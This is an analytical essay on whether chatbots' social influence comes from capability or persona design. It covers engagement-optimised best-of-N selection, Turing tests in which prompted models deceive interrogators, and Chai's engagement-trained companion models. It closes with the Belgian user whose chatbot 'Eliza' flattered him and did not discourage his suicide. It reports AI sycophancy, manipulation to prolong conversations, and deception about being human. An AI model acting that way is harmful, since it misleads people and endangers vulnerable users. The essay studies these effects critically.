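# Social influence of charismatic AI personas with weak reasoning: does it depend on capability or on design?

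## The question and the terms needed to test it

Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. People use chatbots to look things up and write code, but they also confide in them, argue politics with them and, in companion apps (products that offer an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant), sometimes fall in love with them. Social influence is the change these conversations cause in what people believe, feel or do. Some of it may come from how well the model reasons, and some from its persona, the consistent character it presents. Developers set the persona through training, written instructions or the app around the model. A charismatic persona attracts people, keeps them engaged and influences them through its manner rather than the quality of its reasoning.

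One hypothetical model solves hard problems and catches false premises, but its tone is dry. Another gets dates wrong and loses track of arguments, but it is charming. It greets the user by name, asks about their sick cat and calls every plan exciting. Which would do more to change a lonely person's mind, or to keep that person typing until three in the morning?

The answer matters in practice because some proposals for governing AI would cap the capability or size of models. Such a cap would restrict the dry, more capable model first. If the charming model does more of the harm and needs little capability to do it, the cap would restrict the wrong model.

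### Fluency, knowledge and reasoning

Capability means how well a model reasons, recalls facts and completes tasks, as measured by benchmarks (standard tests with known answers). A model can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another, and people easily mistake fluent language for all of them. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) distinguished formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. They judged the models available at the time surprisingly good at formal competence but spotty at functional competence.

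Very small language models can write fluent English while failing to follow the logic of a story. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained such models on simple stories that used only words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with under 10 million parameters wrote several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. In one test prompt, Lily's mom refuses her a dog, and the model has to continue with what Lily asked instead. A model with 2.5 million parameters wrote that she asked her mom if she could have a dog, which is grammatical but repeats the request her mom had just refused. A model with 33 million parameters had her ask her dad for a cat. Grammar scores levelled off at small model sizes, while consistency with the story required larger models. Political argument needs a much wider vocabulary than these stories, so the result doesn't show how small a convincing companion could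 be.

A model can also be strong at reasoning and weak at recalling facts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, one nearly six times the size of the other. Without tools, the smaller model scored 91.7% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, but only 6.7% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The larger model was barely better at the mathematics (92.5%) but almost nine points ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions that rely more on stored knowledge. Calling a chatbot "weak" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is weak at.

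The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "jagged" for such uneven profiles. It also describes a danger of over-reliance, in which users trust wrong answers because the answers sound fluent and confident.

### Size, training and manner

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training sets their values. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token better. Researchers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step. A common rule of thumb is

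training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Model scale means either the number of parameters or the pre-training compute, measured in FLOP. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure, and lists its largest model, Grok-3-beta, at roughly 640 times as much.

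Post-training is any later training that shapes how the model behaves, including its tone and character. Developers may show the model examples of good replies, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. OpenAI post-trained the gpt-oss models to reason step by step and use tools. It mentions that the models have a personality similar to ChatGPT's because the techniques were similar.

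One stage of training can change both how well a model reasons and what it is like to talk to, which makes it hard to test their effects separately. If one company's chatbot influences people more than another's, the cause could be size, better reasoning, a warmer manner or some mixture.

Scale is also different from capability. The smaller gpt-oss model scored 37.1% on the same mathematics test when its instructions set reasoning effort to low and 91.7% when they set it to high, with no change in its parameters. Scale is a convenient stand-in for capability, but an experiment that varies only scale tests only part of the case that capability matters.

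### Choosing among replies

Developers can also change behaviour without changing the main model, by using a reward model, which is a second model trained to score candidate replies. *AdaBoN* (2025) defines it as a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number. Developers choose what the number measures, such as accuracy, politeness, or how long users keep talking.

Best-of-N selection puts the score to work. The main model generates N candidate replies to the same message, and the system sends the one with the highest score. Suppose a user of a companion app writes that they may quit their job tomorrow to trade shares full time. The reward model estimates the chance that the user will write back. With N = 4 and invented scores:

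| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "Most day traders lose money. How many months of rent have you saved?" | 0.46 |
| "That is a big step. What does your family think?" | 0.61 |
| "I love how brave you are! I've been waiting all day to hear from you. Tell me everything." | 0.88 |
| "Okay." | 0.09 |

The system sends the third reply. If the reward model scored the soundness of financial advice instead, the system would send the first. The main model's knowledge of markets is the same in both cases, but the user sees a different persona.

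Suppose one in ten of the main model's replies is gushing, and the reward model always ranks gushing replies highest. The chance that the top-ranked of N candidates is gushing is then 1 − 0.9ᴺ. That is 10% at N = 1, about 34% at N = 4, about 72% at N = 12 and about 88% at N = 20. Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 and 20 candidates, with a reward model trained to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. They class the method as post-training, although it trains only the reward model.

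The method cannot send a reply that the main model never writes, so its replies keep some minimum level of fluency. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) explains that a large N also favours rare, high-scoring replies. These may score well only because the reward model misjudges them, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, given modest conditions on both models, a properly tuned version still beats rival replies in head-to-head comparisons as often as any method can.

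Neither point is very reassuring when the score is engagement. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training replies so that people talk longer or return more often. It can do harm without any hacking, because a reply that keeps someone talking can still be bad for them.

### Opinions, attachment and behaviour

"Influence" can also mean three different things. An AI can change someone's opinions, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate their agreement before and after a conversation. It can create attachment, an emotional bond that shows, for example, in distress at separation. Or it can change behaviour, such as by leading someone to sign something, donate or resign.

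An AI's effect on people's attitudes may not predict its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom talked with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition. In the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points over a control group.

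With only fifteen data points, the correlation is imprecise, and a moderate link could go undetected. The comparison of strategies is more informative. Of the eight strategies, instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions and the least effective at producing signatures. The researchers' explanation is that opinions changed among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came from people who already did.

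What an action requires of people may also matter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) contrasts donating money or time with the "cheap talk" of stating an attitude.

Attachment is even more distinct from the other outcomes. The petition conversations lasted seven minutes on average, too short for a bond to form, and a person can be devoted to a companion without changing any political opinions. Attachment may still lead to the other outcomes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, suggests that once users see a system as a friend or partner, its apparent concern can influence them. This is plausible but needs to be measured. Evidence that larger models shift more opinions on tax policy would not show that users find them harder to leave.

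### Persuasion ahead of intelligence

People have suspected that influence needs little intelligence since at least the 1960s, when some users confided in ELIZA, a rule-based program. The best-known modern version of this idea comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In October 2023 he posted a prediction that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which he said might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He did not say when this would happen or how persuasion would be measured.

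The persuasion half of the forecast has since come true for text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for weeks and could win cash prizes, but the AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more. As far as the researchers could tell, this advantage came from the length and speed of the AI's replies rather than from brilliance or charm. AI replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since been coached fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well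 as true ones.

The "well before" part of the claim is harder to defend. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes the newest models as increasingly superhuman in mathematics and coding too, so persuasion did not reach that level long before those skills did.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that persuasiveness and reasoning ability can separate. Persuaders had to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by revealing the right facts and withholding others. When the target was a strictly rational bot whose knowledge and values the persuader had to discover by asking, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. With human targets, o3 was more persuasive than people were,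 most clearly when it could see what the target knew and valued. Since o3 is not a weak reasoner in general, the experiment shows only that strong persuasion is possible without one particular skill, planning around what someone else knows and values.

In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), Altman recalled that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when its factual errors were a much worse problem. He also described a prospect that seemed scarier to him than bad actors misusing AI or an AI taking over on purpose: one model that the whole world talks to "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it.

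### What each position predicts

If capability drives influence, a larger or more capable model with the same persona should influence people more. In a study of political persuasion, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on more than 19,000 people. They found the models more persuasive than campaign advertisements and attribute this to recent gains in general capability. But their ranking fits that explanation poorly. Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, even though they cite its strong score on a very hard expert exam as a sign of progress. Comparing finished products also cannot isolate the effect of capability, because each company post-trains its models differently.

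If design drives influence, the same model should have different effects when given different personas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leans toward this view for companion apps. One app, Flourish, showed none of the manipulative patterns that others did, which the review takes as evidence that manipulation is a choice. For political opinions, the UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* argues that post-training and prompting matter more than scale. Design in that sense covers more than charm, since the changes that worked best there made models include more facts.

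Both may hold, and a simple equation keeps the possibilities apart. Let C be capability and P the pull of the persona:

influence = a + bC + dP + eCP

We should find a large b if influence depends mainly on capability, and a large d if it depends mainly on design. The last term allows for a persona that has more influence when the model is more capable. A capability cap lowers C, and each unit of reduction lowers influence by b + eP. If b and e are near zero once a model is fluent, a cap set above that level would have almost no effect on influence. The coefficients may differ for opinions, attachment and behaviour.

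Sceptics expect every term to be small outside the laboratory. Cowen, speaking as a professor, told Altman, "I find people pretty hard to persuade, actually." Some of the best evidence for that view comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' own work. Their participants were survey volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, conditions that are hard to reproduce in ordinary life. When the researchers asked again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

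Sceptics attribute the more serious harms to users' prior vulnerability. Most findings on companion apps are observational, and people may seek out an AI companion because they are already isolated. If the sceptics are right, a trial that randomly assigned ordinary users to a charming or a flat persona would find little difference, and the tragic cases would involve people who were already unwell.

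That prediction is testable, but vulnerability and design could both play a part. A persona might have no effect on most people and a large effect on a few, which an average near zero would hide. Altman called psychosis linked to chatbots "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", spoke of "a few basis points" of people close to losing their grip on reality, and expected OpenAI to be able to protect them. In the same interview, he said 10% of the world uses ChatGPT each week. One basis point (0.01%) of those users is about 80,000 people.

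## ELIZA and the 2025 Turing test

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966, is the oldest evidence that a program can win people's confidence with almost no capability. It learned nothing from data and did no reasoning. Weizenbaum (1966) explained its rules in enough detail that a reader can work out a reply by hand.

### How ELIZA produced a reply

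Users typed on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and ELIZA typed back. Its phrases came from a separate file, the script, which listed keywords and the rules for each. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. His best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's own statements into questions.

Suppose the user types "You are very helpful."

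1. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word. Only "you" is a keyword.
2. During the scan it swaps first-person and second-person pronouns, which turns the sentence into "I are very helpful". Nothing corrects the grammar.
3. It picks the keyword with the highest rank. Here there is only one.
4. It tries the patterns listed under "you", in order. One requires the words "I remind you of" and fails. The next requires "I are" with anything before and after it. This fits, and splits the sentence into an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
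5. It puts the last part into the template attached to that pattern and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next sentence that fits the pattern gets the next template on the list, so ELIZA repeats itself only after using them all.

Ranks matter when a sentence contains several keywords, such as "I" and "everybody" in "I know everybody laughed at me". The rules for "I" would give the dull reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he could give that word a higher rank. The program then only had to compare the two ranks to choose the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

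If ELIZA found no keyword, it could print a filler such as "Please go on" or return to something the user had said earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had stored a sentence containing "my" and printed a version of it when it had nothing else to use, but the reply reads like a therapist making a connection.

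### How people reacted

Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The persona therefore made up for missing capability, and users supplied the background knowledge and insight. Telling users at the start to talk as they would to a psychiatrist also helped.

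Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He was struck by how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of credible judgment. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He hoped that explaining how the program worked would dispel the illusion.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Others objected when they learned that he could read their conversations. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* takes its title from that wish for privacy. Weizenbaum concluded that even a short encounter with a simple program could produce delusional thinking in normal people. He proposed restricting the roles that people give to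 computers, and argued that computers should never make important decisions, however capable they become, because they will lack compassion and wisdom.

These stories show that people can confide in a very simple machine. They don't show how common the reaction was, since Weizenbaum published no counts and had no comparison group. Computers that answered in English were also a novelty in the 1960s.

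### ELIZA against modern models

Nearly sixty years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, tested ELIZA alongside modern language models in a controlled experiment. They used the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test. They released the first results in 2025 and the final version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the next year. Each interrogator exchanged messages with two "witnesses" at once on a split screen, a person and an AI, who both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which witness was human.

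The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 users of Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. AI replies arrived after a delay that depended on message length, so that participants could not identify the AI by its speed.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B were each tested with two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona version also told the model to act as a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, received only the minimal version.

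The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| System | Both groups | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, minimal | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 21% | 17% | 25% |

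With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the actual humans in both groups. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either.

GPT-4o's tie with ELIZA is the most surprising result in the table, but it is weak evidence of ELIZA's skill. Many interrogators chose ELIZA because it didn't match their idea of an AI; one thought an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4o may have lost because it behaved just as they expected a chatbot to. In an earlier test, where interrogators spoke to one witness at a time, GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time.

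### Why a few lines of instruction mattered

Interrogators seldom tested intelligence, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They most often explained their verdicts by mentioning linguistic style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many said they just had a feeling.

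Post-training gives modern chatbots the polite, thorough and well-informed manner of an assistant, which is a handicap in a Turing test. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who picked the witness who didn't know something as the human. A persona therefore works partly by hiding the model's capability. For an earlier test, Jones and Bergen had written a persona that told the model to make spelling mistakes and not to know too much, especially about mathematics.

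The minimal instructions gave the models the same goal, but the models didn't work out for themselves how to reach it. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models could appear human but were less able to figure out what that would take.

Jones and Bergen argue that the persona was more than a trick, because the AI had to seem more human than a real person in the same game, which slang alone could not achieve. Their point is fair, but the contest was a little uneven. They concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old too.

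### Persona, model or both

The four results for GPT-4.5 and Llama fit the equation from the previous section, with the share of games won in place of influence. Let C be 0 for Llama and 1 for GPT-4.5, and P be 0 for the minimal instructions and 1 for the persona:

games won = 38 − 2C + 18P + 19CP

Without the persona, switching from Llama to GPT-4.5 made almost no difference (−2 points). Adding the persona gained 18 points for Llama and 37 for GPT-4.5. The 19-point difference is the interaction between model and persona, which appears in both groups of participants. A rough 95% interval for the interaction, calculated from the published counts, is 5 to 33 points. This treats every game as independent, although each person played several.

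So the best result came from combining a persona with a particular model. It is less clear that capability explains why GPT-4.5 played the part better, since the two models also differ in post-training and both were among the strongest available. Jones and Bergen also chose the models and the persona because they did best in a trial of seven models and five prompts. The experiment did not include a small language model with the same persona, which would have been the most useful comparison for this question.

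An earlier experiment comes closer to separating capability from design. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave the same persona to GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. Each interrogator spoke to a single witness. Interrogators judged GPT-3.5 human in 50% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. The gap between the two GPT models was not significant, but with about 100 interrogators per witness, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

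In their first public test, by contrast, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a success rate of only 20% for GPT-3.5 and 49.7% for GPT-4 with its best prompt. That test used many prompts, so the gap may reflect the instructions as well as the model. Together, the two studies suggest that GPT-3.5 could pass about as often as GPT-4 if it had a suitable character to play.

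Some capability is still necessary. ELIZA also had a carefully designed persona, and it failed under questioning. If the harm were passing as human in a short chat, a capability cap would probably have to be set below GPT-3.5 to prevent much of it.

### Later tests

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third study of 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. GPT-5 was about a year newer than Llama, but its lead was under four points, well within the margin of error. This gives little support to the idea that a more capable model benefits much more from a persona. But the study had no minimal-instruction condition, so they could not measure the interaction between model and persona again.

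Machines have done worse in some other tests. In earlier three-party tests with older models, people identified the AI more than 90% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game with two-minute chats and over 1.5 million players. Players facing a bot identified it 60% of the time, even though the bots had personas.

In May 2026 a Finnish team tried to remove the researcher's skill at writing personas from the experiment. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, told ChatGPT 5.2 about the planned test and asked it to write the instructions for the imitator. It wrote a persona of a casual young Finn who forgets details, dodges questions and doesn't try to seem intelligent or helpful. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The limitation that Bergen described may therefore be fading, at least when someone asks the model to design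 a character. However, the sample is small, so the study could have missed a moderate ability among judges to spot the AI.

The judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author in 23 rounds, but they were right in only two. They expected a machine to write formally, so the persona's colloquial style misled them.

Characters with different manners can evidently convince judges that they are human, perhaps because judges have several ideas of how a person sounds. ChatGPT's instructions for the Finnish test warned against constant friendly validation, and Jones and Bergen's winning character was introverted. By contrast, *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024) found an advantage for agreeableness when it compared agreeable, neutral and disagreeable characters played by GPT. Judges took the agreeable one for a human 63.7% of the time, and more of them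 named it the most human than named either of the others.

### Passing as human and influencing people

An interrogator who mistakes the machine for the human has formed a false belief, so the test measures one narrow kind of influence. Jones and Bergen describe it as a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive. But they did not ask whether interrogators liked the witness, trusted its advice or changed their minds about anything else. A fifteen-minute game is also too short to reveal attachment.

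The test could understate or overstate how easily an AI passes as human in ordinary life. Interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to identify it, while most people chatting with a stranger online aren't checking for one. But the AI only had to keep up a character for a few minutes, and nobody stood to lose anything by believing it. A fraudster's chatbot would have to stay convincing when asked for a phone call or a meeting.

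A program can also affect people who know it is not a person. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was and still wanted to be alone with it. Companion apps sell conversation with characters that users can know are software. One of these apps, Chai, has offered a character named Eliza.

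## Chai: a small model trained to prolong conversation

Chai is an app, launched in 2021, where people chat with AI characters and create their own. The characters listed in Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) include "your goth friend", "possessive girlfriend" and "rockstar boyfriend". The app's developer, Chai Research, has published two papers on experiments with its users. In the first, researchers kept the same small model and changed how the app chose among the model's replies. In the second, they compared small models with one more than ten times larger.

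### How Chai trained its system

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) start from the view that a social chatbot should above all be engaging and entertaining. Their main model was GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released publicly. It has 6 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Llama 3 8B.

They first fine-tuned GPT-J (trained it further) on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland.

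Next they needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rate tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so they took the labels from the app's own records. Suppose a conversation contains N chatbot replies. Reply number i gets the label

y = 1 if i ≤ N − K

y = 0 if i > N − K

so the last K replies before the user stopped writing count as failures, and all earlier ones count as successes. (The published formula puts one reply in both groups, evidently by mistake.) With ten replies and K = 2, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. With K = 1, a reply succeeds if the user answers it at all.

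The rule is crude because people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as a bus arriving, and the last reply still gets a 0. These cases should matter less over millions of conversations. A more serious problem, which more data won't fix, is that a false claim or a guilt trip gets a 1 as long as the user writes back.

The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate, from a candidate reply and the conversation before it, the probability that the label would be 1. They mostly used the smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, about 2% as many as GPT-J. In the later experiments, the reward model's input was the last 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The app then applied best-of-N selection to GPT-J's replies, with N = 4.

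### Results with live users

To measure success, Irvine and colleagues used mean conversation length. If D is a set of conversations and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in conversation C, then

MCL(D) = (1 / |D|) × Σ |C|, summed over every C in D.

A few very long conversations would dominate this average. Of 531,044 conversations recorded for one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but about 500 had more than 5,000. The researchers therefore excluded conversations with more than 100 messages. This makes the average stable, but it also removes the heaviest users, who are the most likely to have formed a bond with a character.

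In each test, some users were randomly assigned the plain chatbot and others the same chatbot with a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies lengthened conversations by 51%. The largest gain in the detailed results is 54%, for a version that also used a different fine-tuning of GPT-J. The paper's summary mentions "up to 70%", but no experiment in the paper reaches that figure. Choosing among sixteen candidate replies instead of four added a further 14%, and combining this with the 51% gain would give about 71%, which may be the source of the 70% figure.

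The researchers followed groups of new users for thirty days to measure retention, the share who are active on a given day after their first conversation. They compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing the button that generates a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
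|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most also had the lowest retention, so the effect of optimising for engagement evidently depends on the label. The gap in retention between the first two rows is about twice its combined margin of error, so it is probably real, but the gap between the last two could be chance. An optimistic reading is that people return to an app whose replies they like, and that prolonging each session is a less effective way to keep them.

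All these percentages are relative. If 10% of users of the plain chatbot were still active after a month, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%. Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual shares.

The gain in conversation length also grew with the amount of training data, by about 11.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in labelled replies, and it was still growing at 24 million replies. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5.0 points. A popular app collects such labels whenever anyone uses it, so its owner can improve engagement without building a larger model. The researchers also hoped to use each new batch of conversations to retrain both models in turn.

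### Manner or better replies?

All users in these tests talked to the same GPT-J model, so the gains came from design, as the first section defined it, rather than from a more capable main model.

It is less certain that the gains came from charm. A 6-billion-parameter model often writes replies that are confused or contradict what it just wrote. If a reward model only removes the worst of four candidate replies, the chatbot seems more competent to users even though its manner has not changed.

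One of the smaller experiments supports this explanation. Chai asks users to rate a small share of replies from one to four stars, and Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on those ratings. Training the models to predict whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and at least three stars by 9.8%. Training them to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than favouring the best ones. But models trained on whether people kept talking did far better than any of these, so removing bad replies may not fully explain the gains. The researchers didn't analyse what the winning replies had in common, though we could have learned a lot from a sample of a few hundred.

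Fine-tuning also affected how long people talked to the model. Pygmalion and Chai's own model are both versions of GPT-J, with the same size and pre-training but different fine-tuning. When neither used a reward model, Pygmalion's conversations were 16% longer. The reward model lengthened conversations with both, and the gains from fine-tuning and the reward model roughly added up.

Speed mattered as well. When the researchers deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay cost 6%. Fast replies also helped AI beat the elite debaters.

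### Three small models against GPT-3.5

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several small models could replace a large one. It used Pygmalion (6 billion parameters), Chai's own model (6 billion) and Vicuna (13 billion). For each reply, the app picked one of the three at random and gave it the whole conversation so far, including what the other two had written. Users saw a single character throughout.

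The comparison model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at 175 billion parameters. Each system served its own group of new users for thirty days. The paper gives the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. Lu and colleagues measured engagement by how much of the time users were active, and summarised it by its starting level and its trend over the month. The table shows both relative to Pygmalion, and higher is better.

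| System | Parameters | Starting engagement | Trend | Computation per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion | 6 billion | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Chai's model | 6 billion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Blend of all three | 6 or 13 billion | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 0.5 | 1.4 | 29.2 |

The blend beat GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention with about a twentieth of the computation. But GPT-3.5 beat each of the small models alone on engagement, which Lu and colleagues say they expected given GPT-3.5's size.

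Chai had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and given each a reward model. GPT-3.5, which was available only through OpenAI's paid interface, had neither advantage. The blend's win therefore doesn't show that small models are better companions than large ones, since a large model with the same tuning might have won easily. But GPT-3.5 still kept people more engaged than the individual small models, which Chai had tuned for that purpose, and this is evidence that capability or scale helps.

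Slow replies may also have put GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues compare computation but don't report how long users waited, and the earlier paper found that even one second of waiting matters.

It is not clear why blending worked. Lu and colleagues credit the diversity of the three models, which each bring different strengths. Random selection can't make any single reply more intelligent, though a good reply from one model gives the next something better to continue from. Perhaps users enjoyed a less predictable character. Among the small models, size made little difference. Vicuna had twice the parameters of the others but was no more engaging than Chai's own model. It started with lower retention than the blend but lost users more slowly, and Lu and colleagues estimated that it would need around a year to catch up.

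Both papers come mainly from people at a company that profits when users stay longer, and neither is very polished. The first still has "X%" in place of a result. But Irvine and colleagues released their models and anonymised conversations, so outsiders could check part of the work. Randomly assigning users to groups of thousands is also a stronger method than most researchers studying companion apps can use.

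The larger limitation is that both papers measured engagement, and neither measured whether users became attached to a character, believed what it told them or acted differently elsewhere in their lives. Returning to an app after a month is a modest change in behaviour, and one that crossword puzzles can also produce. Longer conversations give a chatbot more opportunity to influence someone, but the experiments don't show how often it does.

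### The death of a Belgian user

In early 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with a Chai character called Eliza. The original report, La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), draws on the saved conversations and a long interview with his widow and her parents. It calls him Pierre, a pseudonym.

Pierre worked as a health researcher and had two young children. Over about two years he had become more and more anxious about climate change. He read about it obsessively, withdrew from his family, became very religious, and came to believe that only technology could prevent disaster. A year before his death he had gone through a difficult period, and his wife had urged him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

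According to La Libre, Eliza's replies almost always endorsed his reasoning and never contradicted him. Researchers call this sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The conversations began with topics such as overpopulation and economic growth, then became romantic and later mystical. Eliza's replies included claims that his wife and children were dead and that he loved Eliza more than his wife. When he raised the idea of sacrificing himself so that AI would save the planet, the character did not try to dissuade him. His widow described Eliza as a drug he could no longer do without, and said she was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza. A psychiatrist he had occasionally consulted agreed.

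Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the death "a grave precedent". Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that, after hearing of the death, the company had worked around the clock to add a feature that shows a supportive message under conversations about unsafe subjects. In one example the company supplied, a character gave the details of a suicide helpline. When Vice's reporters tried the updated app, it still produced dangerous content on request.

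La Libre first wrote that Eliza used ChatGPT technology. Later coverage, including its own interview with an AI expert, *Chatbot Eliza my analysis*, identified the model as GPT-J. Chai's other co-founder, Thomas Rialan, confirmed this to Vice and said it would be wrong to blame GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI. He was unusually direct for a developer about where the persona came from, attributing "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" to Chai itself.

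Chai was testing different systems on different groups of users around that time, and the reporting doesn't establish which one Pierre had, or whether a reward model chose the replies he read. Eliza was the app's default character, but users had created several others with the same name and their own instructions. Nobody has shown that training for engagement made Eliza agree with everything he wrote, though it is plausible.

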